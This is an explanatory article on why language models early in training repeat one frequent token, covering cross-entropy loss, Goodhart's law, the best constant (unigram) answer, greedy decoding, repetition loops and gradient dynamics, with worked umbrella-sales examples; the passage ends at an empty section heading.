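# Goodhart's law and models that predict only the most frequent token

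## Next-token prediction, the loss, and Goodhart's law

A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train one by adjusting its internal numbers to lower a single score, the loss. In small models, and early in the training of larger ones, the loss can fall a long way while the model barely uses what it reads. Whatever the prompt, it repeats one very common word or punctuation mark, as in "the the the" or a row of commas. This looks like an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

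A teaching example shows what the failure looks like. In *Chapter 5* of the code for the textbook *Build a Large Language Model From Scratch*, Raschka trained a small model on one short story and, after each pass, printed its continuation of the words "Every effort moves you". The loss started at 10.99 and was near 8 after the first pass, when the continuation was a row of commas, a full stop and blank space. After the second pass, the loss was near 6 and the continuation was "and, and, and" to the end of the line. The third pass gave "and I had been", and by the tenth the model was reciting sentences memorised from the story.

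Raschka also held out a tenth of the story to test the model on text it had not trained on. The loss on that part fell from 10.98 to 6.62 by the end of the second pass and never went below 6.13 after that. About nine tenths of this improvement therefore came while the printed output was still commas and "and". The exact fraction means little because the story has only 5,145 tokens. Still, anyone watching only the loss would have thought the run was going very well.

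Others interpret the same output as cheating. A hobbyist training a 270-million-parameter model asked for help on the forum of the PyTorch software library, under the title *Help training Titan+MIRAS, model learns to cheat loss*. The loss was around 2, yet the model's reply to "Explain AI" ended in "the the the the". To judge whether the model was cheating, one has to know what the loss measures and how a program turns a model's output into text.

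### From text to a loss

A token is a word, part of a word or symbol that a model reads and predicts as one unit. A model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens, each with its own number. Raschka's model uses the 50,257-token vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. With this vocabulary, the words "every effort moves" become 16833, 3626 and 6100.

Next-token prediction doesn't need people to label the data, because the text supplies the correct answers. The program takes a passage as input and uses the same passage, shifted by one token, as the targets. For the input "every effort moves", the targets are "effort", "moves" and "you". At each position, the model predicts the next token from the tokens up to that point, which are called the context.

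A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has a hidden state at every position in the sequence. This is a list of numbers (768 in Raschka's model) that each layer rewrites. Earlier words can affect a prediction only through attention, an operation that copies information from earlier positions to later ones. If attention carries nothing useful, the hidden state can reflect only the current token and its place in the sequence.

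After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Over $N$ predictions,

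$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. In Raschka's example of six predictions by an untrained model, the correct tokens received probabilities between about 0.000005 and 0.00008, and the average negative logarithm was 10.79. This is close to the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, which is $\ln V$ for a vocabulary of size $V$, or about 10.8 for GPT-2. In a separate note on models with low loss and poor text, Raschka recommends checking an untrained model's loss against $\ln V$, since a model that starts much lower probably has a bug.

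The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next, not on how the model arrived at it. Suppose one model gives "the" a probability of 5% everywhere because the word is common, and another gives it 5% in a particular sentence based on the sentence's grammar. If "the" comes next, both models have the same loss at that position. The second model does better overall only if using the sentence leads, on average, to higher probabilities for the right tokens.

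### Training and printing

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The program runs the model on a batch of text, computes the loss, and works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$ for the gradient (the list of those slopes), and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Raschka's run used AdamW, a common refinement of this rule, with a learning rate of 0.0004. A larger run takes tens of thousands of steps. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can load later to see what the model did at that stage.

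The model outputs only probabilities. Separate code generates text by using them to pick a token, adding it to the context and running the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. In Raschka's example, with a vocabulary of nine words and the prompt "every effort moves you", greedy decoding gives "forward" every time. A thousand random draws gave "forward" 582 times, "toward" 343 times, "closer" 73 times and "inches" twice. Sampling can also use a temperature, which changes the probabilities by dividing the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, "forward" came up 985 times in a thousand, and at 5, the draws included "pizza" 32 times.

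An early checkpoint's output depends heavily on the decoding method. Thomas (2026), in *How an LLM becomes more coherent as we train it*, saved 57 checkpoints of a 163-million-parameter model over a two-day training run and sampled from them at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At step 617, less than 2% of the way through, the model continued Raschka's prompt with "and to was, in the, a, The your of- and". Thomas thinks it had mostly learned which tokens are common. The sampled tokens vary, but greedy decoding from a model that had learned only word frequencies would repeat its most likely token endlessly. By step 1,234 the samples already contained phrases, such as "the rest of the mainstay in all of his team".

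### Three conditions that share the name "collapse"

People call several different things collapse, and a training run can show one of them without the others.

A model gives a constant answer when its probabilities are the same whatever the input. Detecting this requires comparing its probabilities for different prompts, because a single sample isn't enough to tell. The constant answer with the lowest cross-entropy loss gives each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. On ordinary English, this has a much lower loss than giving every token the same probability.

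Another is text that consists of one repeated token. A model that assigns the same probabilities in every context always produces this under greedy decoding, because its most likely token never changes. But models that depend heavily on their context produce it too. As Raschka explains, every token the model generates becomes part of the context for the next prediction, so a phrase that has appeared twice may become more likely to appear a third time, and greedy decoding then keeps choosing it. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues note in a paper on fine-tuning that repetitive text persists in models with billions of parameters and is worst under greedy decoding.

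By this standard, the samples at the start of this section are less clear than they look. Raschka's second sample alternates between "and" and a comma. A constant answer cannot produce that pattern, so the model was already using at least the latest token. The hobbyist's model is even further from a constant answer. Its loss of 2 is much lower than a model can reach on ordinary text while ignoring its input, so unless the code had a fault, the model relied considerably on context when it predicted its training text.

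Bugs in the code can also make a model output the same token repeatedly. On a course forum, suhlee (2021) described a model that printed only newline characters while its loss fell to 0.044. The student had mistakenly put a newline at the front of the targets. This would also have shifted the other targets by one place, which may explain the low loss. If the target at each position is the character the model has just read, the model only has to copy it.

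Representation collapse, finally, concerns the hidden states. In this condition the vectors for different positions or inputs point in nearly the same direction. The usual gauge is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two parallel vectors and 0 for two at right angles:

$$\cos(h_a, h_b) = \frac{h_a \cdot h_b}{\lVert h_a\rVert\,\lVert h_b\rVert}$$

If the last hidden state were identical for every input, the logits would be too, and the model would give a constant answer. Nearly parallel hidden states don't guarantee this, because the final weights can magnify the small differences that remain. A constant answer also doesn't require similar hidden states. If the final weights were all zero, every logit would be equal and the answer would be constant, however much the hidden states varied.

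### The loss as a proxy

Developers usually want a model that continues a text sensibly, and later perhaps one that answers questions, rather than a low cross-entropy loss for its own sake. The loss is a proxy objective, the quantity that training optimises in place of the behaviour developers want. Raschka points out that it averages errors over single tokens and does not directly score factual accuracy, instruction following or the coherence of a paragraph. All of these depend on the model using earlier words to make its predictions, and the loss can fall by several nats before the model does even that.

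In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue that any metric is only a proxy for what people care about. In one of their examples, researchers looked for the entries in patients' records that best predicted a future stroke, and found accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies among them. The records showed who had gone to a doctor and been diagnosed with a stroke, rather than who had had one, so the model was largely picking out people who use health care a lot. Thomas and Uminsky apply Goodhart's law to machine learning in general because training a deep learning network consists of lowering a cost function, which makes a measure the target by definition.

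### Where Goodhart's law comes from

The law began as a joke about British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and one of his early tasks was to find out whether incomes and interest rates could predict the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms would hold. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relation looked quite stable. The Bank used this as one argument for ending its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, because if the relation held, interest rates alone could control the money supply.

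It broke down within a couple of years. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart attributes much of it to the change of regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better rates. At one point some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight away. Narrow money, which the Bank was not using as its main gauge, kept to its old relation. Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and the failure was almost always worst for the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

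Goodhart stated the law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry by Goodhart, calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales in April may well predict weddings in June and births a year or so later. Restricting ring sales would not slow population growth as a government might hope, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

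The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She wrote it about examination results in *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. She was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had put the law in terms of measures and targets a year earlier. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, likewise credit Goodhart with the original remark, Hoskin with the rewording and Strathern with its popularity.

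The two wordings make somewhat different claims. Strathern's is about a measure that loses its value, while Goodhart's is about two quantities whose relationship held while people only observed it but broke down when someone tried to use it for control. In Britain, it broke down largely because banks and their customers changed their behavior.

For a language model, the two quantities are the loss and the use of context. Over a whole training run, the loss falls as the model uses more context, and Thomas says loosely that a lower loss means a better model. Gradient descent involves no banks or borrowers who could respond to a new rule, but early in training the loss still falls steeply before the model makes much use of context. Developers chose the loss to stand for a model's ability to predict from what it has read, so it is unclear what a falling loss means while the model hardly uses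 what it has read.

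## The best answer that ignores the input, and how it prints as one word

Suppose an umbrella stall keeps a log of its daily sales, and a language model has to predict the next figure. The log contains only four figures, each a single token: 0 (40% of the log), 1 (30%), 2 (20%) and 5 (10%). A model that ignores its input has to give the same answer every day, and the best answer depends on the loss.

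### Four losses and their best constants

Under cross-entropy, the answer is a set of probabilities. Let $p_i$ be the share of token $i$ in the log and $q_i$ the probability that the model always gives it. The average loss is then

$$L(q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ is the unigram entropy. It depends only on the log, so no choice of $q$ can change it. The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It can't be negative, because $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$:

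$$\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} \;\le\; \sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i q_i - \sum_i p_i = 0$$

The two sides are equal only when $q_i = p_i$ for every token. The best constant prediction is therefore the unigram distribution, and its loss is the unigram entropy.

A model that is nearly certain of a merely common token has a higher cross-entropy loss than one that predicts the true shares. For the stall, giving each figure a probability of 25% results in a loss of $\ln 4 = 1.386$ nats, and using the true shares results in 1.280. Putting 97% on "0" and 1% on each of the other figures results in 2.775, twice the loss of uniform guessing. Compared with using the true shares, this lowers the loss from 0.92 nats to 0.03 on the 40% of days when the stall sells nothing. But on the other 60% of days, the right figure has a probability of only 1%, and the loss is 4.61 nats.

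The error rate, which is the share of wrong answers, has a different best constant answer. A model that always answers with token $k$ is wrong on a share $1 - p_k$ of days, so its best choice is the most frequent token. Here that is "0", which is wrong 60% of the time. Picking a figure at random according to the true shares would be wrong $1 - (0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2) = 70\%$ of the time. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, describe both answers by imagining someone who has to predict the next word in a language they don't know. That person should name the most frequent word if they can give only one, and use the word frequencies if they can give probabilities.

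Developers do not train on the error rate directly because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every answer unchanged. The slope of the error rate is then zero, so it gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust the weights.

The other two losses apply when the answer is a number and near misses count for something. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, derives the best answer for each. For squared error, the expected loss of answering $a$ when the outcome is $Y$ is

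$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-a)^2] = \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2a\,\mathbb{E}[Y] + a^2$$

The expected squared error of an answer $a$ has slope $2a - 2\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$, which is zero at the mean, so the mean is the best answer. For absolute error, the slope is the share of outcomes below $a$ minus the share above it, so the best answer is the median. At the stall, raising the answer from 0 towards 1 takes it further from the truth on 40% of days and closer on 60%, so the average error falls. Raising it past 1 takes it further away on 70% of days and closer on 30%, so the average error rises.

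These three losses have three different best answers for the same log:

| Constant answer | Error rate | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the most frequent figure | 60% | 1.20 | 3.60 |
| 1, the median | 70% | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| 1.2, the mean | 100% | 1.08 | 2.16 |

A constant forecast can score better than an informed one when the loss doesn't match the quantity being forecast. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), a simulated forecaster knows how volatile an asset is each day and forecasts its true expected value. A "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist has the lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), although its squared error is much worse (7.61 against 5.07). The asset's value is usually low and occasionally very high, so its median is less than half its mean. When the informed forecaster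 gives the median instead, its absolute error drops to 0.86, below the pessimist's.

### Absolute error and the forecast that is always zero

If more than half of the outcomes are zero, the median is zero. Suppose the stall opened only on dry days, and sold no umbrellas on 70% of them, one on 10%, two on 10% and five on 10%. Forecasting the mean, 0.8, every day would give an average absolute error of 1.12. Forecasting zero every day would give 0.80, the lowest error of any constant forecast.

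Companies face this problem when they forecast demand for spare parts and slow-selling goods. *Error measures*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, gives three examples of random demand averaging 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period. The median is zero in all three, so a flat zero forecast minimises the mean absolute error, even though it is useless for deciding how much to stock. On a real online retail dataset, *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025) reports that the all-zero forecast had the lowest scaled absolute error, 1.84, against 2.08 and 2.41 for two forecasting methods. (Scaling divides the error by that of a simple benchmark, which doesn't change which constant is best.) The all-zero forecast also came first on the Carparts and RAF datasets. The paper therefore treats the score as descriptive and doesn't base decisions on it.

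The effect can occur even in models that use their input perfectly. Suppose a second stall sells nothing on 90% of dry days and 55% of wet ones. Median sales are zero in both kinds of weather, so knowing the weather doesn't improve a forecast scored by absolute error. It can still improve one scored by squared error, because mean sales can differ. This is one reason *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) prefers squared error to absolute error as a training loss for such series.

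In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a forecasting model Google released in August 2026, on several kinds of simulated series. In one, a sale occurs in 30% of periods and averages five units. TimesFM-3 predicts a range of possible values and gives the median as its single forecast. The true median of this series is zero in every period, so a perfect version of the model would print only zeros. Always forecasting zero has an expected absolute error of 1.5, compared with about 2.1 for always forecasting the mean. On series of this kind, Ebrahim and colleagues found no advantage for TimesFM-3 over simple benchmarks built from past sales.

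Cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss, meaning its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. So if the weather changes the probabilities at all, a model that ignores the weather has a higher expected loss than one that uses it correctly.

### What the context is worth

Suppose now that each entry in the first stall's log begins with the weather, and that dry and wet days are equally common. The shares of the four sales figures are:

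| Weather | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| All days | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The overall shares are the same as before, so the best constant answer still has a loss of 1.280 nats. A model that uses the weather and gives the right probabilities for each kind of day has a loss of 0.940 on dry days and 1.168 on wet ones, or 1.054 on average. Its most probable figure is now "0" on dry days and "1" on wet ones, which raises accuracy from 40% to 60%.

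The difference between the two losses, 0.225 nats, is the mutual information between the weather and the sales. For a context $C$ and a next token $X$,

$$I(X;C) = H(X) - H(X \mid C) = \sum_c p(c) \sum_i p(i \mid c)\,\ln\frac{p(i \mid c)}{p(i)}$$

Here $H(X)$ is the unigram entropy, and $H(X \mid C)$ is the conditional entropy, the lowest loss any model can reach using the context. The formula on the right averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities in each context and the overall shares. At the stall, the divergence is 0.213 nats on dry days and 0.238 on wet ones. Mutual information is zero only if the context makes no difference to what comes next.

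The loss at the stall can fall by at most 0.332 nats from its level under uniform guessing. About a third of that, 0.106 nats, comes from matching the overall shares, which needs no context. The remaining 0.226 nats is the mutual information.

### From four tokens to fifty thousand

In a real vocabulary, knowing the token frequencies alone reduces the loss far more. In *Unigram toy model is surprisingly rich* (January 2026), Liu calculated the unigram entropy for 50,304 tokens, the vocabulary size of a small open-source model called NanoGPT. The calculation assumes Zipf's law, under which the second most common token appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Uniform guessing gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}304 = 10.83$ nats. Predicting the unigram distribution gives 7.57, which is 3.26 nats lower.

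A loss of 7.57 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 1,900 tokens, which is a large improvement but still far from competent prediction. The most common token accounts for only 8.8% of tokens, so a model that always gave it 97% probability and spread the rest evenly would have a loss of 13.08, well above that of an untrained model. A model whose loss has fallen to around 7.5 therefore cannot be nearly certain of the one word it prints over and over.

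Real token frequencies follow Zipf's law only roughly, so 7.57 is an estimate for ordinary text. For comparison, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters and almost the same vocabulary size, on human-written text. Its loss works out at about 2.5 nats. By this rough comparison, token frequencies account for about two fifths of the drop in loss from uniform guessing to GPT-2 Large, and context accounts for the rest.

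A network can easily represent the unigram distribution. In Liu's construction, the hidden state is a single number that always equals 1, and the final weight for each token is the logarithm of its share, $p_i$. The logits are then $\ln p_i$, and the softmax turns them back into $p_i$. This construction fails if the same weights also convert input tokens into vectors, as they do in NanoGPT, but adding a layer that rescales the vectors makes an exact solution possible again.

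Trained models contain something close to this construction. *GPT2 is unigram-ist*, a blog post, describes a search for one fixed hidden state that would make GPT-2's final weights produce the word frequencies of its training text. For the trained small and medium models, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those frequencies and the best vector's output was 0.07 and 0.08, respectively. Before training, when the weights were random, the figures were 11.42 and 7.78. The worst errors were on very rare tokens, whose probabilities came out too high. A model whose hidden state stayed near this vector would give nearly the best constant answer, whatever it had read.

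### How a spread of probabilities prints as one word

The unigram distribution spreads probability across different tokens. At the stall, a model that has learned it gives 30% to "1" and 20% to "2" every day. Greedy decoding prints only the most probable token, so the output is "0 0 0 0 0" for as long as the program runs. In effect, greedy decoding turns the best constant answer for cross-entropy, which the model learned in training, into the best constant answer for the error rate.

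If the program samples tokens at random instead, the same model prints something like "1 0 0 2 0 1 5 0 1 2", with each number appearing about as often as it does in the log. It would print ten zeros in a row about once in 9,500 tries. Neither output depends on the input, but only the greedy one looks broken. With the Zipf frequencies, about one sampled token in eleven would be the most common one, and the output would be a jumble of common words like the one Thomas sampled from an early checkpoint.

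Lowering the temperature changes the output from a jumble of common tokens to one repeated token. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For the Zipf frequencies, the most common token's probability rises from 8.8% at temperature 1 to 61% at 0.5 and 99.9% at 0.1. The model's weights and loss are the same at all three temperatures.

This makes it harder to call the repeated word a way of cheating the loss. The loss scored the model's probabilities, not the printed text, and those probabilities reflected the right frequencies but not the context. The model did learn these frequencies, but the program that prints the text hides them.

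Greedy decoding can also hide that a model uses context. Suppose the stall's log records which half of the month it is, and the shares are 0.42, 0.28, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first half and 0.38, 0.32, 0.2 and 0.1 in the second. A model that has learned this perfectly gives different probabilities in the two halves, but "0" is the most probable figure in both, so greedy decoding prints the same row of zeros as before and accuracy stays at 40%.

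Here, using the context lowers the average loss by only 0.0012 nats, but the reduction could be much larger. If half the days had shares of 0.40, 0.39, 0.11 and 0.10 and the others had 0.40, 0.21, 0.29 and 0.10, using the context would lower the loss by 0.035 nats, about thirty times as much, and greedy decoding would still print only zeros.

### Why finished models also repeat themselves

To measure how often a trained model repeats itself, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of passages were repetitive. Sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities reduced this to 0.22%, close to the 0.28% for text written by people, but the sampled passages were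 often incoherent.

The greedy passages were also far more predictable than human writing. The model's loss on them was about 0.4 nats per token, against 2.5 on human text. People rarely choose the most predictable word many times in a row. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because speakers avoid stating the obvious. They conclude that picking the most probable text is the wrong goal for open-ended writing, however good the model is.

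The stall example supports them on this point. If sales were independent of the weather and everything else, the true probabilities would be 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% every day. A perfect model of the log would give exactly those probabilities, and greedy decoding would still print only zeros.

Holtzman and colleagues also found that each repetition of a phrase made another repetition more probable, for nearly all the phrases they tried, including random ones. A constant answer can't produce this effect because its probabilities never change.

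Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when a loop becomes impossible to leave. Under greedy decoding, this happens once the token that continues the loop is the most probable one at every step. Under plain sampling it never happens, because every other token keeps some chance of being drawn. Many programs use top-p sampling, a compromise that draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 90%. At that threshold, if the next token of the loop has a probability of at least 90%, it is the only candidate. Chen and Wang fed eleven open models passages repeated up to 200 times. Across their tests, top-p sampling at 90% made 71% to 100% of the loops impossible to leave during the last ten repetitions.

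Top-p sampling from a constant answer would print a mixture of words, because with Zipf frequencies the top token has a probability of 8.8%, far below the threshold. A model that keeps printing one word under top-p sampling has probably become much more confident in that word than accurate word frequencies would justify.

Loops like these are still a practical problem, especially in structured text such as lists and data records. Chen and Wang found that, at default settings, loops occurred in 21% of structured texts from Qwen3-4B and 16% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. For prose, the figures were 0% and 7%.

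Some fully trained models fall back to a single token when given very little context. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) gave 17 models only the last two tokens at each step, always took the most probable next token, and ran this from 96 random starting pairs. In eight of the models, at least 30% of the runs ended up repeating a single token, and at least 30% reached the same final token. In the smallest Pythia model, 80% of runs ended in repetition, usually of the newline. Two larger GPT-Neo models, trained on the same text, also reached the newline in more than half of their runs but almost never stayed on it.

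The result depends on this artificial condition. In a related experiment by Vera Zúñiga, widening the window to 16 tokens eliminated the self-repeating endings in four of six models. This fits with earlier findings, summarised in *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), that repetition is linked to uncertainty about the next token and is more common in smaller models.

Researchers disagree about what starts a loop when the context is long. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* that the training loss itself produces models that give too much probability to repeats and frequent words. Trained models may well do this, but the loss alone can't explain it. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities, including the probability of a repeat, so a model that overrates repetition has not reached the minimum.

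Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, provide evidence for this second explanation. They tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. A perfect copy would loop no more than QwQ-32B, so most of the difference has to come from what the smaller model failed to learn.

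Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the best constant answer. Suppose there are $n$ equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. The training text takes the correct step with probability $1-p$, and otherwise takes an easy step that is the same in every situation, such as going back to the beginning. A learner that cannot tell the situations apart does best by giving the easy step probability $p$ and each correct step probability $(1-p)/n$, which is the unigram distribution over steps. With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the easy step gets 30% and each correct step gets 14%, so greedy decoding always takes the easy step, even though the training text takes the correct step 70% of the time.

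Pipis and colleagues then set up this situation as a maze. Five paths leave a junction, and one of them leads to the goal. The training examples step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. A transformer with about 85 million parameters did not learn which path to take. Under greedy decoding, it mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in 5.48% of mazes, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. When the paths were shorter, the model learned the correct turn and the loops almost disappeared.

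The transformer handled the maze well except at one turn, so it was not giving a constant answer. At that turn, it ignored the part of its input that it had not learned to use, and its probabilities were close to the average over all mazes. Sampling shortened the loops, but the model still had not learned the turn. In a version where the training examples sometimes tried a wrong path, the model at temperature 1 took 67.4 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have needed 24.6.

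## Why gradient descent learns the constant answer first

At the umbrella stall, using the weather lowers the loss about twice as much as learning the overall shares does. A small network trained on the log would still usually learn the shares first, because gradient descent combines the gradients from many examples. The parts that these gradients have in common add up, while the parts that depend on context partly cancel or start out very small.

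In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) call the constant answer with the lowest loss the optimal constant solution. They found that trained networks' predictions often move towards it as the inputs become less like the training data. The same solution also appears early in training, before the network has learned much.

### The gradient on the output bias

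Many networks add a learnable number, called a bias, to each logit. The bias is the same for every input, so raising it makes a token more probable everywhere. To find its gradient, let $y_i$ be 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The loss on one example is

$$\ell = -\sum_i y_i z_i + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its slope with respect to the logit $z_i$ is $q_i - y_i$, where $q_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$. The bias $b_i$ is simply added to $z_i$, so it has the same slope. Averaged over the training data, this becomes

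$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \bar q_i - p_i$$

The gradient is the model's average prediction, $\bar q$, minus the unigram distribution, $p$.

Suppose the model of the stall starts by giving each of the four figures a probability of 25%. The gradient for the biases of "0", "1", "2" and "5" is then (−0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15), so the first two biases rise and the other two fall. With a learning rate of 1, a single step lowers the loss from 1.386 to 1.343, two fifths of the way to the unigram entropy of 1.280.

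Splitting the gradient by weather shows what the average leaves out:

| Average slope | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry days | −0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wet days | 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| All days | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Dry days push the bias for "0" up by 0.45, and wet days push it down by 0.15. The average is an upward push of 0.15, and each kind of day differs from it by 0.30, in opposite directions. Because the same bias applies to both kinds of day, these differences cancel and only the average remains.

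Gradient descent tends to learn weights tied to particular contexts more slowly than the bias, partly because fewer examples contribute to their gradients. If a text contains 1,000 equally common contexts and a weight affects the prediction in only one of them, one example in 1,000 contributes to that weight's gradient, while every example contributes to the gradient on the bias.

The bias stops changing once the model's average prediction matches the token frequencies. A perfect model's predictions also average to these frequencies, so a zero gradient on the bias doesn't mean that a model ignores its input.

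### The same effect without a bias

Some language models, including GPT-2, have no output bias. They compute the logits by multiplying the last hidden state $h$ by a table of weights $W$, with one row for each token. If the hidden states have a component in common, its product with $W$ can act as a bias.

Let $m$ be the average hidden state, and suppose the model currently gives the same probabilities $q$ for every input. The average gradient on the weights is

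$$\nabla_W L = \mathbb{E}\big[(q-y)\,h^\top\big] = (q-p)\,m^\top - \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)$$

The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(y,h)$ measures how much the next token and the hidden state vary together. The term $(q-p)\,m^\top$ is the bias gradient multiplied by the average hidden state $m$. A step along it changes the logits of every input whose hidden state shares the component $m$.

For the stall, suppose the hidden state is (1, 0.1) on dry days and (1, −0.1) on wet ones, so the average is (1, 0). The two vectors are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. If all the weights start at zero, the gradient is again (−0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15) on the weights that multiply the first number, and (−0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0) on those that multiply the second.

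One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the logit for "0" by 0.15 on every day. The weather adds only 0.003 on dry days and subtracts 0.003 on wet ones, so the shared change is fifty times as large. The weather's effect is this small because the small difference between the hidden states shrinks both the gradient and the effect of the changed weights on the logits.

Liu's construction is the extreme case because the hidden state is always the number 1, so it has only the shared component. Real hidden states may have little in common at first, but training can create a shared component. If a layer adds a learnable vector to every final hidden state, the average gradient on that vector is $W^\top(\bar q - p)$. This is the same mismatch between predictions and token frequencies, passed back through the output weights. Every example again contributes to it.

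### Why the loss then flattens

Once the model outputs the unigram distribution, $q$ equals $p$ and the shared term disappears. The remaining gradient on the output weights is

$$\nabla_W L = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,h)$$

If the hidden states hardly vary, this is close to zero, however informative the context is. In the example, a small step lowers the loss at a rate equal to the sum of the squared gradients. That sum was 0.05 for the shared part at the start and is 0.0014 for the weather, so the loss now falls about 36 times more slowly. This looks like a plateau on a loss curve, even though most of the possible improvement is still to come. If the hidden states differed by a tenth as much, the rate would be another hundred times lower.

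The lower layers could end the plateau by making the hidden states differ more from one another, but their gradient passes through the output weights. In the example, these weights started at zero and so far respond to little except the component that the hidden states share. The gradient therefore mostly lengthens or shortens the hidden states along that shared direction.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) analyzes one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss for a simple model initialized at the token frequencies. The new weights contain a part that doesn't depend on the input and a noisy estimate of the correlation between the next token and the tokens before it. This estimate approaches the true correlation as the number of training examples grows. When there are few examples, the signal that would move the model away from the constant answer is weak and mixed with chance coincidences.

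Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, prove a more general condition under which the gradient is zero. The gradient for each weight is the average of the model's prediction error multiplied by the weight's effect on the log probabilities. Suppose that the predictions and every weight's effect on them depend on only part of the input. If the predictions are also correct given that part, the gradient is zero. A model can therefore stop improving when its predictions are as good as they can be using only that part of the input.

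The constant answer fits this condition as the case where no part of the input matters. The condition on the weights is strict, though. In the stall example, the predictions ignore the weather, but some of the weights would still affect dry and wet days differently, so the gradient is small rather than zero. Varre and colleagues apply their result to transformers that learn statistics from their input sequence. Even the simplest solution they study counts the tokens in that sequence, so it isn't a constant answer.

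### One mode at a time

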